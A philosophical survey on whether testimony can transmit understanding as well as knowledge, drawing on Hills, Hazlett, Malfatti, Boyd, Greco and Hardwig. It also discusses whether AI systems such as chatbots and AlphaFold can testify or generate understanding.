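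This is a good reply to the argument as stated, but it shows less than it seems to. If understanding always brings the abilities with it, someone who lacks them does not understand, whether the abilities are parts of understanding or effects of it. Alice still cannot deal with water, and a speaker who wants her to understand still has to bring about whatever would enable her to. The "because" is also weak evidence. People say a glass broke because it was fragile, though being fragile may be nothing more than being apt to break.

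His case against the other premise is stronger. Hills says that cognitive control comes from practice, and Hazlett replies with a cooking tip from the chef Jacques Pépin. If you touch the tip of your thumb with your index finger and press the muscle below the thumb, it feels as firm as rare meat. With the middle finger added it feels like medium-rare meat, with the ring finger like medium, and with the little finger like well-done. A cook who hears this can test a steak correctly at the first attempt. The tip builds on his existing ability to feel and compare firmness, but being told it gives him a new ability.

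Stephen Grimm agrees with many pessimists that understanding is an ability, but he thinks that speakers can pass on both know-how and understanding. Some philosophers would add that know-how is itself propositional knowledge. On their view, someone who knows how to centre clay knows that a certain way of doing it works, though she has to think of it in a practical way. But Hills points out that even philosophers who hold this view accept that know-how is hard to pass on by testimony. Whether testimony can transmit an ability seems to depend on the ability and on what the hearer can already do, not on how philosophers classify it.

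### What is left of the argument

Testimony can give people abilities, as Pépin's tip does for the cook and the textbook does for Bob. But a weaker argument for distinguishing understanding from knowledge survives. If a hearer has the necessary concepts and good reason to trust the speaker, hearing the cause is enough for her to know it, but it may not be enough for her to handle new cases. Alice and Bob trust the same book and know the same things, yet only Bob can work out what a flat ammonia molecule would be like. Optimists rightly point out that knowledge also depends on what the hearer brings. But understanding requires her to bring more, and being a good judge of sources is not enough. This difference does not depend on understanding being an achievement, because Bob may have seen the answer at once.

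The weaker argument shows that a speaker who names a cause can count on a suitable hearer to come to know it, but not to understand it. It does not show that Bob's understanding came from anywhere other than the book. The first claim also holds only above a certain level, since Morita grants that at a low level, understanding why something happened and knowing its cause are often interchangeable, and admits that it is hard to say where the difference begins. In one of Morita's tests, a student learns that typhoons in the northern hemisphere turn anticlockwise because of the Earth's rotation, and someone then asks him about water running out of a bath. He should realise that the effect matters only on a very large scale, even if his teacher never said so. This shows how demanding the standard can be, since many people who get the question wrong surely have some understanding of why typhoons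 turn.

New cases are still the best test of whether a reader or a language model has gained more from a text than the ability to repeat it. But Alice struggled because she had only a single sentence that named a cause. Most chemistry textbooks also draw the molecule, explain how the pulls combine, and then give water as an exercise.

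## Can a speaker convey more than single statements?

A full chapter on ammonia would give Alice more to work with than one sentence, but adding sentences will not help if sentences cannot convey understanding. Pessimists have two arguments that they cannot. One starts from Plato's jury, and the other from the fact that people often understand things through maps and diagrams.

### What the jury did not see

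In the *Theaetetus*, Plato's jurors judge correctly on hearsay but lack *episteme*, perhaps because they never saw the event. Hazlett notes that the standard dictionary of ancient Greek gives "acquaintance with a matter" as the first meaning of *episteme*. If understanding is a kind of acquaintance, testimony cannot supply it, just as a description of Kinshasa cannot acquaint a stranger with its streets.

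Hazlett replies that people understand many things they are not acquainted with. A parent who finds no ice cream bars left can understand why without having seen the children take them. It is hard to say what acquaintance with natural selection or the Industrial Revolution would be. The parent is also a counterexample to the weaker claim that understanding must rest on acquaintance with whatever a person understands, because she works out what happened from the evidence. Hazlett allows that some things, such as a complicated basketball strategy, may make no sense until a person sees them. But this does not set understanding apart from knowledge, because some facts are so incredible that nobody should believe them on another person's word.

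The jury is an awkward example for modern pessimists. The jurors lack first-hand evidence of a plain fact, such as who attacked whom, but most epistemologists today would say that reliable witnesses can give them knowledge of it. If the passage proves that hearsay cannot give understanding, it also seems to prove that hearsay cannot give knowledge, which pessimists do not believe.

### Maps, diagrams and the "overly simple model"

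Linda Zagzebski argued in 2001 that understanding concerns how parts relate to one another and to a whole. A person's understanding may therefore take the form of maps, graphs, diagrams and three-dimensional models as well as, or even instead of, propositions, which are what statements express. If testimony can pass on only propositions, it seems to leave out much of a person's understanding.

Hazlett answers that this is plausible for large and complex subjects but not for easy cases, such as understanding why the pillow is in tatters. He also points out that people know things they cannot put into sentences. A birdwatcher may know exactly what a house wren looks like without being able to say how it differs from similar birds. Someone may know precisely where Traverse City is but be able to convey it only by pointing to a spot on her hand, which works because Michigan's lower peninsula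 is shaped like a mitten.

When she points, she shares what she knows, although no sentence of hers expresses it. Hazlett thinks pessimists overlook such exchanges because they assume an "overly simple model" of testimony, in which a speaker says that something is so and a hearer believes it. He gives three kinds of counterexample:

- **Showing.** A speaker says "he danced like this" and imitates the dance.
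- **Explaining.** Someone asks a father whether his daughter is an introvert. He refuses to say yes or no, and answers that she steals the show at dinner parties but finds them exhausting.
- **Storytelling.** A speaker puts events into a narrative, and the hearer comes to share the speaker's way of looking at them.

These examples are a good answer to the claim that testimony is limited to sentences, but they do not show that a hearer who receives a diagram will understand it. Gordon (2016), in *Social epistemology and the acquisition of understanding*, recalls listening carefully to lectures on anomalous monism, Donald Davidson's theory of how the mind relates to the body. Gordon trusted the lecturer and believed what he said, but understood the theory only after drawing several diagrams at home. Diagrams made the difference, as Zagzebski would expect, but having to draw them may also have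 mattered.

### Stories

On Rachel Fraser's account of storytelling, a hearer who accepts a story takes on a perspective as well as a set of beliefs. A perspective is a set of habits that affect what a person notices, wants to find out and infers. In an example that Hazlett borrows, one speaker describes a town by giving driving directions, and another gives much the same facts as if reading them off a map. People who hear the directions will find it easier to say whether to turn left on the way from the station to the church, while those who hear the other description will find it easier to say whether the church is north of the station. So although Alice could not answer new questions, the way a speaker arranges facts can affect which ones a hearer can answer.

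Fraser also compares a medieval annal with a retelling of it. The annal lists a hard winter in 709, poor crops in 710, floods in 712, Charles's devastation of the Saxons in 718 and great crops in 722. In the retelling, the Saxons invade and make years of hardship worse. Charles then defeats them, and a great harvest follows. The retelling connects these events, but the annal records no invasion and does not link the harvest to the war. A story can convey connections that are not there, and David Velleman has argued that people often mistake the emotional closure a story gives them for an understanding of what happened.

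A speaker at Oxford's Jowett Society (2022) argued that narrative lets people communicate understanding, not just knowledge. It is less clear whether someone who tells a story has also told the hearer the connections in it. At Columbia University's *Colloquium* (2026), Fraser discussed speakers who put the same information into competing narratives, and asked whether they are responsible, as testifiers, for the frames they choose. For Hazlett, one mark of testimony is that the hearer is entitled to blame the speaker for an error. If hearers cannot blame a speaker for a misleading frame, they have picked it up from the story without the speaker vouching for it.

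### Adding to what the hearer already understands

A single sentence can do more than state a fact if it connects with what the hearer already believes. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd calls testimony "cooperative" when the hearer's existing beliefs do much to explain and justify what she gains from it. It is "predominantly deferential" when they do little, as when someone who has never heard of Frida Kahlo learns that she died in 1954. In one of Boyd's cases, Sascha thinks it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures, but he orders cuttlefish. His sister Audrey tells him that he shouldn't, because cuttlefish are really smart. Sascha now understands why he shouldn't eat them, mostly for reasons he already had.

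Boyd argues that Audrey's testimony can be the source of Sascha's understanding even though Sascha contributes to it, since every hearer contributes something. One might object that Audrey only supplied a premise and Sascha drew the conclusion. Boyd accepts that testimony sometimes works like this. If a colleague describes bad working conditions and the hearer concludes that he ought to join the union, his knowledge comes from inference, not testimony. But Audrey told Sascha the conclusion as well as the premise.

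Boyd also distinguishes testimony that justifies understanding from testimony that merely causes it. Testimony is merely a cause when a professor suggests that a logic student try a proof by contradiction and the student finds the proof. The student would still understand the proof if he learned that the professor had said the first thing that came to mind. Sascha's understanding, by contrast, depends on trusting Audrey, since he would lose it if he decided that she knew nothing about cuttlefish.

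This test is useful, but it doesn't distinguish Sascha from the worker, who would also have to think again if his colleague had lied about the conditions. It also shows that Sascha relies on Audrey only for a fact about cuttlefish. He would still connect intelligence with the wrongness of eating an animal whatever he thought of her. Cooperative testimony can complete a person's understanding, but Boyd's cases do not show that a speaker can supply such connections to someone who has none.

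### Why the same sentence helps one student and not another

Malfatti offers a model of what a hearer already has and how new information fits into it. She represents a person's outlook as a pair, W = ⟨B, R⟩. B is the set of things that the person believes or accepts. R is the set of relations among them that she is aware of, such as one belief's following from another or being evidence for it. Suppose that an event has happened, and let *p* be the statement that it happened. When someone fails to understand the event and is aware of this, at least one of three things is true:

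1. She cannot derive *p* from W, so the event surprises her.
2. *p* contradicts something in W, so the event puzzles her.
3. *p* is isolated in W, so she can do nothing with it.

She understands the event once she has rearranged W so that *p* fits. If she could not derive *p*, she may need new beliefs, or only new relations among the beliefs she has. To remove a contradiction, she has to give up a belief. If *p* was isolated, she has to connect it to the rest of the subject, including the event's consequences. Someone who could say what led to the execution of Louis XVI in January 1793, but not what followed from it, would not fully understand it.

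Malfatti uses this execution to show how a true explanation can fail, but if we extend her example slightly, it also shows how the same explanation can succeed. Two students, Nora and Tom, ask their teacher why the king died. She answers that he was sentenced to death at a regular trial, and both believe her. Each adds the trial to B, and adds to R that the trial explains the execution, so both can now derive the fact that puzzled them.

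But Nora is convinced that Louis had absolute power, and she thinks an absolute monarch is the source of the law and cannot be subject to it. The trial contradicts this, so she now has a new puzzle in place of the old one. Tom knows that the revolutionaries had abolished the monarchy four months before the execution, and he sees that this left Louis open to prosecution. The teacher's sentence fits what he already believes, so he understands. A third student who had never heard of the Revolution could believe the same sentence but be unable to use it.

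The teacher can give Nora a reason to stop believing that Louis was still above the law by telling her that the monarchy had been abolished. Malfatti observes that testimony normally adds to a hearer's beliefs, so Nora has to give up the old belief herself. But a speaker can point out that two of her beliefs conflict, explain why, and help her decide which to keep.

Trusting the speaker completely would not be enough for understanding. Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers imagine an angel telling Isaac Newton that gravity is not a force but an effect of the curvature of space-time. Newton believes the angel, but he lacks the concepts and mathematics to use the information, and it contradicts the rest of his physics.

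On this model, knowledge is easier to pass on because a person can often add one fact without changing the rest of W, whereas understanding usually involves a large part of W. But the model supports pessimists less than it may seem to, because Malfatti allows that people can learn relations from others as well as facts, so a speaker could supply any kind of thing in W. The difficulty is knowing what a particular hearer lacks, so Malfatti thinks that good explainers are sensitive to what their hearers already believe and adjust what they say.

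Malfatti also sees a weakness in the model, since a false explanation may fit perfectly. Someone who knows little astronomy may hear that planets seem to move backwards because they travel on small circles, called epicycles, while orbiting the Earth. This removes the listener's puzzlement, but the listener still does not understand the apparent backward motion. Malfatti does not want to require that everything in W be true, so she proposes two checks instead. A person's beliefs should continue to work in practice, and the person should compare them with other people's beliefs, especially experts'. These checks work against epicycles today, but a medieval student of astronomy could have believed in epicycles and passed both. Malfatti leaves open whether passing them is enough for genuine understanding.

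### Lectures, questions and learning in stages

If a speaker has to find out what the hearer lacks, telling may be only part of the exchange. Gordon considers the principle that a hearer will come to understand a subject if the speaker understands it and the hearer, having no good reason for doubt, believes what the speaker says about it. The matching principle for knowledge is plausible enough that philosophers need unusual cases, such as the infatuated Quinn, to challenge it. Gordon thinks the principle for understanding is obviously false, because many students trust their lecturers and still don't understand the subject.

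Gordon therefore looks at counselling, where speakers do much more than tell. One client says that his colleagues leave him out because they dislike him, and the counsellor asks what evidence he has. Another always blames himself, and cannot see that he acted reasonably until the counsellor asks what he would advise someone else to do. Gordon calls an obstacle like either of these a "block" to grasping. In Malfatti's terms, the counsellor's questions help clients to remove beliefs, which telling does not do directly.

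Counsellors also suggest interpretations, for instance that a client reacts as he does to his manager's displeasure because of how his parents disciplined him. The client may agree and add a memory of a frightening aunt, which brings both of them closer to understanding. Counsellors have to offer these interpretations tentatively, because some clients will accept a confident one on the counsellor's authority even if it is wrong.

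Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, is more optimistic about lectures. He thinks understanding is systematic knowledge of how things depend on one another. To fully understand why a house burned down, for example, a person has to know how the fire depended on an explosion and on the house being made of wood. Greco describes a series of history lectures as "extended testimony". If testimony can pass on knowledge of one dependence, he sees no reason why extended testimony could not pass on knowledge of a whole system of them.

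Greco also distinguishes between bringing information into a community and distributing it within that community. Scientists need strict standards for accepting a new result, but their colleagues can then learn it from them more easily. A customer should not trust a car salesman in this way, because the two are not working together to share information. Schools and universities exist partly to distribute systematic knowledge, and Greco points to their curricula, accreditation and peer review as evidence. The best teaching also trains students to produce knowledge themselves. Chemistry students do experiments mainly to learn how to run them, not to check the results. Greco thinks pessimists are partly right because teaching has this further aim.

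Gordon's experience is a problem for Greco, because the lectures on anomalous monism explained a whole system and many students still didn't understand it. Greco could reply that the students believed the lecturer's statements without knowing how the parts of the theory depended on one another. That may be right, but then systematic knowledge is also hard to get from lectures. And even if universities are good at spreading understanding, they may not do it by telling, since most also set essays and exercises.

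In *Transmitting Understanding*, Walters (2025) argues that the transmission of understanding is less unified than philosophers usually assume. It has three stages, she says, and their different features explain why people's intuitions about it conflict. She draws on theories of how culture spreads, some of which stress imitation and others the ways people transform what they learn. She adds mechanisms of "delayed epistemic vigilance", which let a community divide up the mental work of transmission. This kind of account would fit the case of a student who at first can only repeat her teacher's explanation and sees weeks later why it is right.

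A learner can still get her understanding from a speaker even if, as pessimists say, she has to rework the explanation for herself. A folk song still passes from one singer to another when each of them changes it a little.

### Is this still testimony?

It is better to ask whether the hearer holds what she has gained on the speaker's word than to try to settle the argument by redefining testimony. This test is based on Hazlett's conditions for a testimonial exchange. Optimists would not win by counting all teaching as testimony, since Zagzebski always allowed that good teachers help students to understand, and Hazlett says pessimists would make their view uninteresting if they counted only single statements.

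Showing, explaining and storytelling can all pass this test. For example, a reader who learned the shape of the ammonia molecule from a drawing in a book would give up her belief if she found out that the book was a hoax. Questions do not pass the test. Katherine Hawley, whom Gordon quotes, notes that even generous accounts of testimony leave out genuine questions. A client who reaches a wrong conclusion in answering a counsellor's question cannot say that the counsellor told him so. Gordon does not call these exchanges testimony, and presents them as a reason to look beyond it.

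A proof does not pass the test either. If a teacher takes a pupil through a proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, the pupil can check each step and would still believe the conclusion if he stopped trusting her. This seems to be the kind of teaching Hills calls propagation, which gives first-hand knowledge.

Most lectures and textbooks mix the two. A chemistry student takes it on trust that nitrogen attracts electrons more strongly than hydrogen does, but can see for herself why three equal pulls in a flat triangle cancel out. "Extended testimony" is therefore a slightly misleading name for a lecture course, because she does not take all of it on the lecturer's word. The course may well give her understanding, and on the liberal conception of transmission her lecturer can share the credit.

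The writer of a history book also cannot ask readers what still puzzles them. Nora's teacher can ask her, learn that she thinks of Louis as an absolute monarch, and correct that mistake. The writer has to guess which mistaken beliefs readers will have, and a reader whose mistake the writer did not foresee has to find it without help.

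## Can someone who does not understand a subject help others to understand it?

The father in the house fire case understands why the house burned down, and Nora's teacher understands why Louis XVI died. It is natural to think they could not have helped anyone else understand these events without understanding them themselves. Someone confused about a subject might say something useful by accident, but it seems she could not explain the subject on purpose.

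Many philosophers similarly hold that a hearer can come to know something on a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. The best-known counterexample is Lackey's Stella, a creationist schoolteacher whose pupils come to know facts about evolution from her that she does not believe. Malfatti (2019) argues in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* that hearers can also gain understanding from a speaker who lacks it.

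### A climate change denier who teaches well

In Malfatti's example, a high school asks its science teacher, Lilith, to run a seminar on climate change. She reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. She explains accurately how greenhouse gases from human activity warm the planet, and her students believe her. Lilith thinks the warming is natural and unavoidable, and that the planet will later cool on its own. But she considers it a teacher's duty to present what most scientists think.

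Malfatti separates two things that Lilith might understand. One is the theory that humans are causing climate change, and the other is climate change itself. To understand a theory, a person must:

1. know which statements belong to it;
2. know how those statements depend on one another;
3. be able to draw the right inferences within it;
4. be able to use it to make predictions;
5. know what the world would be like if it were true;
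6. know what mechanisms, according to the theory, produce the things people observe.

None of this requires believing the theory. A historian can understand Ptolemy's epicycles. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen takes no view on whether the unobservable things described in physics exist, but he has written a book on quantum theory, and Malfatti thinks it would be absurd to say that he doesn't understand it. Lilith meets all six conditions. On a school trip to the Alps, she could point to a shrinking glacier and say that it will be gone in about a hundred years unless emissions fall.

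To understand climate change by means of the theory, a person must both understand the theory and accept it. If understanding the theory were enough, people could understand their own personalities by mastering astrology. Lilith understands the theory but doesn't accept it. Her students accept it because she never adds "according to the theory" to what she says, so they assume, as hearers normally do, that she believes what she asserts. Malfatti concludes that Lilith transmits her understanding of the theory to her students and generates in them an understanding of climate change that she lacks.

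### Does Lilith really fail to understand?

One could object that Lilith understands climate change as well as anyone, since she can explain it, make predictions and answer "what if?" questions. In that case, she is only passing on understanding she already has.

Philosophers who think understanding requires true beliefs can simply answer that Lilith is wrong about the cause of the warming. Malfatti does not want to rely on this answer, because the requirement is controversial. Elgin points out that physicists understand real gases with the help of a model in which molecules have no size and do not attract one another, though no such gas exists. Malfatti therefore gives two reasons that do not depend on truth. Lilith knows of two rival explanations and prefers the one she is less able to defend. She also disagrees with nearly all the experts, though she has probably seen only part of their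 evidence. A referee objected that Galileo disagreed with the experts too. Malfatti replies that Galileo was an expert himself and had considered the evidence as carefully as his opponents had.

Malfatti seems right that something is wrong with Lilith's position. If a student asks why the glacier is shrinking, Lilith gives the correct answer, but if a friend asks her over dinner, she sincerely gives a false one. However, she already grasps every connection that her students come to grasp, and lacks only their belief in the theory. Stella's pupils gain belief too. A pessimist who thinks that nobody can pass on a grasp of connections could accept everything Malfatti says about Lilith, because Lilith has that grasp herself. Malfatti accordingly claims only that speakers can generate understanding of a phenomenon if they understand the theory that explains it.

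Robert Audi raised a different worry about teachers like Stella. A teacher who teaches a theory she rejects at her school's request might also have taught that the Earth is flat if the school had wanted that, so her students would be lucky to have heard the truth. Malfatti (2025), in *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, answers that Stella and Lilith would have refused, because both are firmly disposed to teach whatever the best available evidence supports. Malfatti distinguishes this disposition from sincerity, or saying what one believes, which would have led Lilith to mislead her students.

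This is a good answer, but it makes the two teachers unusual. They are reliable about a subject on which their own beliefs are false, and their students can learn from them only because they are reliable. Malfatti also accepts that the students must not find out what Lilith really thinks, since they would then begin to doubt her authority.

### Are the scientists the real speakers?

Stella took her lessons from textbooks, and Lilith took hers from scientific reports. Several critics of Lackey hold that the pupils' knowledge really comes from whoever wrote the books. They weaken the original requirement so that someone in the chain of speakers must have the knowledge, but not necessarily the last speaker. Stella is not a counterexample to the weaker requirement, and neither is Lilith as described so far, since climate scientists understand climate change.

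Malfatti answers by extending the story. Lilith's sister Yael, who studies animal behaviour in India, tells her that rats are multiplying in the south and ruining crops. No scientist has thought this worth investigating. The region is heavily polluted, so Lilith reasons that it should be warming especially fast if the theory is right. The heat and lack of water may have killed off the cats that would otherwise eat the rats. Malfatti supposes that this explanation is correct and that Lilith teaches it to her students. Lilith does not understand why there are so many rats, because she does not accept the theory on which her explanation depends. Nobody else has thought of the explanation, so her students are the first people to understand.

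The extended story answers the critics, because nobody earlier in the chain had this understanding. But the students' position is now weaker, because they rely on a guess that nobody has checked, from a teacher who privately thinks it is false, instead of a theory that thousands of scientists had tested. If they take the guess as established, they are right partly by luck. In fact the theory does not support Lilith's reasoning, since carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere and does not especially warm the places that emit it. Malfatti can choose a better example, but the mistake is typical. A speaker who repeats what experts have written inherits their reliability, but she can lose it as soon as she applies their theory to something new.

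### The detective and the witnesses

A much simpler way to gain understanding from people who lack it is to combine the facts they report. Suppose a painting disappears from a museum overnight. A guard tells a detective that the alarm went off three times that week for no reason, so he disconnected it. A cleaner mentions that a man from the lighting company left a large toolbox in the cloakroom. The company's receptionist says it sent nobody. None of the three can explain the theft, but the detective now can. Someone triggered the false alarms so that the guard would disconnect the system, and the thief carried the painting out in the toolbox.

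Malfatti says in a note that a hearer who already understands part of a subject can use a speaker's information to understand more of it. The speaker need only know the information, or perhaps just have a true belief about it. She leaves such hearers out because she wants to know whether a speaker can help someone who starts with little or no understanding.

The detective depends on the witnesses, and would have to reconsider his conclusion if the cleaner had made up the toolbox. But he made the connections himself, and cannot defend them by saying that the witnesses told him so. Pessimists can accept that this happens, since they think hearers always have to assemble their own understanding. When the source is a machine, it is harder to tell whether someone is learning as students do in Lilith's classroom or as the detective does.

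### Sources without beliefs

An AI system may be a source without beliefs of any kind, false or true. Baggio (2025), in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, asks whether people can gain knowledge and understanding from such a source. Closure principles in epistemology say how knowledge extends from premises to the conclusions that follow from them. Counter-closure principles go in the other direction, and Baggio discusses three:

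- **Inference.** If someone knows a conclusion solely by inferring it from a premise, she knows the premise.
- **Testimony.** If a hearer knows something solely on a speaker's word, the speaker knows it.
- **Understanding.** If a hearer understands a phenomenon solely on the basis of a speaker's testimony, the speaker understands it.

All three express the idea that inference and testimony can only transmit existing knowledge or understanding, and that a source that lacks it cannot provide it.

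Baggio thinks the principle fails even for inference. In an example from Ted Warfield, a man with a meeting at 7 p.m. looks at his watch, sees that it is exactly 2:58, and concludes that he is not late. It is really 2:57, so his premise is false, but he surely knows that he isn't late. Baggio's explanation is that the man could fall back on a nearby true belief, that it is about 2:58. In a contrasting case, someone sees a classmate, Nogot, driving a Ford that he says is his, and concludes that somebody in the class owns a Ford. Nogot is lying, but another classmate happens to own one. This time there is no nearby truth to fall back on, so the conclusion is true only by luck. An imperfect source can therefore contain some errors that do no harm to what a reader concludes from them.

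In discussing testimony, Baggio adds a case about an imaginary AI system, HealthBot-X, to those of Stella and Lilith. A man named Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for over five years, and his doctors cannot explain them. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and medical history into the system, which suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors follow the suggestion, confirm the diagnosis and treat him successfully. Baggio argues that in all three cases, a competent source provides information, and people who rely on it gain knowledge or understanding that the source lacks. On this view, a source's competence depends on how well it does its job, not on what it believes.

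The comparison works better for knowledge than for understanding. Tom's doctors are more like the detective than like Lilith's students, because they already know how nerves control muscles and can see for themselves how the diagnosis accounts for the symptoms. So they do not understand Tom's illness solely because of the output, and the third principle does not apply to them. Baggio replies that the output alone gives them a basic understanding, which the test then deepens. But an output that names a disease gives them roughly what "faulty wiring" gave the boy, and they understand more than he did because of their training.

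Baggio also notices that the doctors are experts while the students are not. He imagines a mathematical genius who presents a correct proof to experts without committing himself to any of it. This example does not help much, because experts who check each step no longer believe the result on his word.

Tom's partner would be a better example. Suppose she asks the system why his muscles stiffen, and reads that the disease weakens the signals that normally let muscles relax. She knows no neurology, but this makes sense to her. If the system in some way grasps the connection, then like Lilith it lacks only belief. If it doesn't, then a source can convey a connection without grasping it, which Lilith could not do. The partner's understanding does not seem to depend on whether language models understand what they produce. A printed leaflet could have helped her too, though somebody who understood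 the disease would have written it.

Baggio cites AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to show that AI systems do more than repeat what people have written. Scientists knew the physical principles but could not apply them to such complicated molecules. AlphaFold therefore gave biologists knowledge that nobody had before, which is a problem even for the weaker requirement that someone in the chain must have it. It is less clear that AlphaFold gave them understanding. A protein's shape is a fact, which biologists combine with what they already know to explain what the protein does. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, finds it puzzling that algorithms nobody can follow seem to produce new understanding. This is less puzzling if scientists often use the results as the detective uses his witnesses, since he does not need to know how a witness's memory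 works.

### Can a machine testify?

Philosophers usually assume that someone who testifies intends to communicate something. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) observes that this appears to rule out current AI systems, which probably have no intentions. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that asserting something is an action, and that a machine cannot answer for what it asserts because it cannot be responsible for its actions. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* objects that there is no thinker behind such text whom a reader could question.

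Baggio answers that people can judge how well something performs without holding it responsible. A heart is good if it pumps blood reliably, and an AI system may likewise be good or bad at providing accurate information. This is true, but it does not show that an AI system can testify, since people can also judge how accurate a thermometer is, and few would say that a thermometer testifies.

In *Knowledge from AI* (Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, or SERRC, November 2025), Orestis Palermos argues that Greco's notion of massively shared agency challenges the assumption that AI cannot testify because it lacks intentions. The notion is roughly that very many people can act together through an organised practice without each of them intending the result. For instance, nobody intends each individual announcement on a railway's departure board, but the railway is still telling passengers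 something. If AI outputs are similar, though, the speaker includes the people who built the system and perhaps those who wrote its training text, and many of them understand a great deal. So although Palermos's approach makes it easier to say that AI systems testify, it also makes it harder to say that they generate understanding which their source lacks.

To avoid the argument over definitions, Bell proposes treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, much the way scientists use models, and relying on the comparison only where AI systems and humans are alike in the relevant respects. This seems sensible, since Hazlett's conditions for a testimonial exchange, for example, fit AI systems only in part. A reader would give up what she had learned from a chatbot if it proved unreliable, and she can refer a sceptic to it for further reasons. But it is unclear whom she should blame if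 the chatbot is wrong.

Unlike a book, a chatbot can also respond to what a particular reader finds puzzling. Malfatti describes a student who sees wild flamingos at Lake Constance and assumes they escaped from a zoo. His teacher realises that he thinks the lake is too cold for them. She points out how warm it is for November, and suggests that the birds came north because their old home had become too hot and dry. Malfatti calls this ability to see things from a learner's point of view "epistemic empathy".

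Malfatti then told ChatGPT, at the time running on the now outdated GPT-4, that she had seen the flamingos and found it weird. It offered three explanations she had not asked for: the birds had strayed while migrating, had escaped, or had been released by someone. When she asked how to explain the birds to a four-year-old, it suggested saying that they were travellers who perhaps wanted to see the lake and say hello. She was impressed by how well it adapted to the child. But a child who believes that flamingos visit lakes to say hello does not understand why they are there, so an explanation can suit its audience without helping them understand.

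Malfatti thinks ChatGPT can act as though it cares about what its users learn, but could never actually care. She thinks caring matters because a teacher who cares is less likely to start teaching falsehoods for money. But if the point of caring is to keep a source reliable, something else might keep a machine reliable.

### When reliable answers discourage questions

A source's reliability may itself discourage people from seeking understanding. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes believing something because one sees the reasons for it from believing it because it comes from a reliable source. According to Hila, language models, the systems behind chatbots, can support only the second kind of belief, because they pass on information whose reasons other people have already worked out. The more reliable the answers are, the less reason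 people have to work anything out themselves. If whole professions rely on such answers, fewer people will be able to say why their beliefs are true. Hila recommends norms for individual users, rules within institutions and, if necessary, legal limits.

The claim that these systems only pass on what people have already worked out does not fit AlphaFold. But this objection does not answer the worry about incentives, which is compatible with everything Baggio says. Tom's partner can come to understand his illness from an AI system, but she can also accept the diagnosis, follow the treatment plan and never ask why it works. People have always been able to treat a good doctor's advice the same way, but a chatbot gives answers on nearly every subject, at any hour, and usually for less than a doctor charges. Hila's argument cannot settle how much this reduces people's understanding, which needs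 to be tested by experiments on what they learn from AI answers.

Herman and Lara-Steidel (2025) see a similar danger in universities, where most exams test knowledge rather than understanding. They think AI can help students understand a subject but cannot make them understand it, or even appear to, without their own effort. They therefore recommend exams that test understanding. This could work well in oral exams, where the examiner can ask about a new case. It is less promising for essays written at home, because a student can submit a chatbot's good explanation without reading it.

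## Can a community understand what its members take on trust?

People who accept a chatbot's answer without asking why it is right do what scientists do every day. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that nobody can avoid this. He lists some of his beliefs, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but there is too much for him to gather it all.

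Hardwig argues that a layperson, B, is entitled to believe what an expert, A, has established if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. For example, B may have checked A's qualifications. Hardwig does not count this as evidence for the claim itself, because B's finding out about A's evidence does not strengthen the case for the claim. One could object that an expert's word is evidence, much as a smoke alarm is. Hardwig replies that most of his argument still holds as long as B's reasons depend on A's.

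Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who reads up on an illness and diagnoses himself will probably do worse than one who asks a doctor. The patient can check the doctor's reputation only by asking other doctors. Hardwig admits that if the best doctors disagree, the patient may have to suspend judgment.

### Ninety-nine authors

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reports an experiment on short-lived subatomic particles called charmed particles. The team needed about 50 person-years to prepare the equipment and perhaps another 50 to collect the data. Five groups in different places then examined more than two million photographs and found 47 of the events they were looking for. Hardwig says that many of the physicists listed on such a paper do not know how the team got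 a given number in it. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory if the results had required it.

He reduces this kind of work to a chain of five people:

- A knows that *m*.
- B knows that *n*.
- C knows that A knows that *m*, and that if *m*, then *o*.
- D knows that B knows that *n*, that C knows that *o*, and that if *n* and *o*, then *p*.
- E knows that D knows that *p*.

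Hardwig thinks it would be absurd to deny that science produces knowledge, so he leaves the reader to choose between two accounts of who knows that *p*. Perhaps D and E know it "vicariously", without having the evidence and maybe without fully understanding what they know. Or perhaps only the community of five knows it, and E can say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig suspects that philosophers will find the second account easier to accept, because it preserves the old idea that a knower must understand what she knows and have evidence for it.

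The choice looks different for understanding, because vicarious understanding is hard to believe in. If E could understand something merely by knowing that D does, the boy in the house fire case would understand why the house burned down as soon as he knew that his father did. The community answer places knowledge and understanding in the same subject only if a community can understand things, and the chain does not show that it can. Someone sees each step, as C sees how *o* follows from *m* and D sees how *p* follows from *n* and *o*, but no one sees all of them.

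### What it could mean for a group to understand

Understanding is social in a weak sense when one person understands something with other people's help, as Watson does with Holmes's help. Malfatti (2025), in *The Social Fabric of Understanding*, calls understanding a social achievement partly because someone has usually taught us or shared a perspective with us. In Hardwig's chain, understanding is spread across the members, since each holds part of an explanation that nobody holds as a whole. A further claim is that the group itself understands, in addition to any understanding its members have.

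Boyd defends this further claim in *Group Understanding*, with an example from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins. When the navy ship USS *Palau* suffered a serious malfunction, its crew brought it safely to anchor. According to Hutchins, no one on the bridge, including the captain and the navigator, could have done this alone. A natural explanation of the crew's success is that the crew knew what to do, and Boyd thinks people have similar reasons to say that groups understand things.

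On the simplest account, which Boyd calls deflationary, a group understands something if all or most of its members do. One difficulty is that members may know different explanations for the same thing. Suppose half the members of a safety board understand why a bridge is dangerous because they know about its rusted cables, and the other half because they know about its cracked foundations. Every member understands why the bridge is dangerous, but it is unclear which explanation is the board's.

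Boyd prefers an inflationary account, on which a group's understanding does not depend solely on whether its members understand. It is hard to see, however, how a group could grasp a connection that no member grasps. Boyd proposes that grasping works differently in groups, where it consists in the way members depend on one another. But dependence alone seems insufficient, because the clerks in a badly run office depend on each other's files, and the office may still be unable to explain its own decisions.

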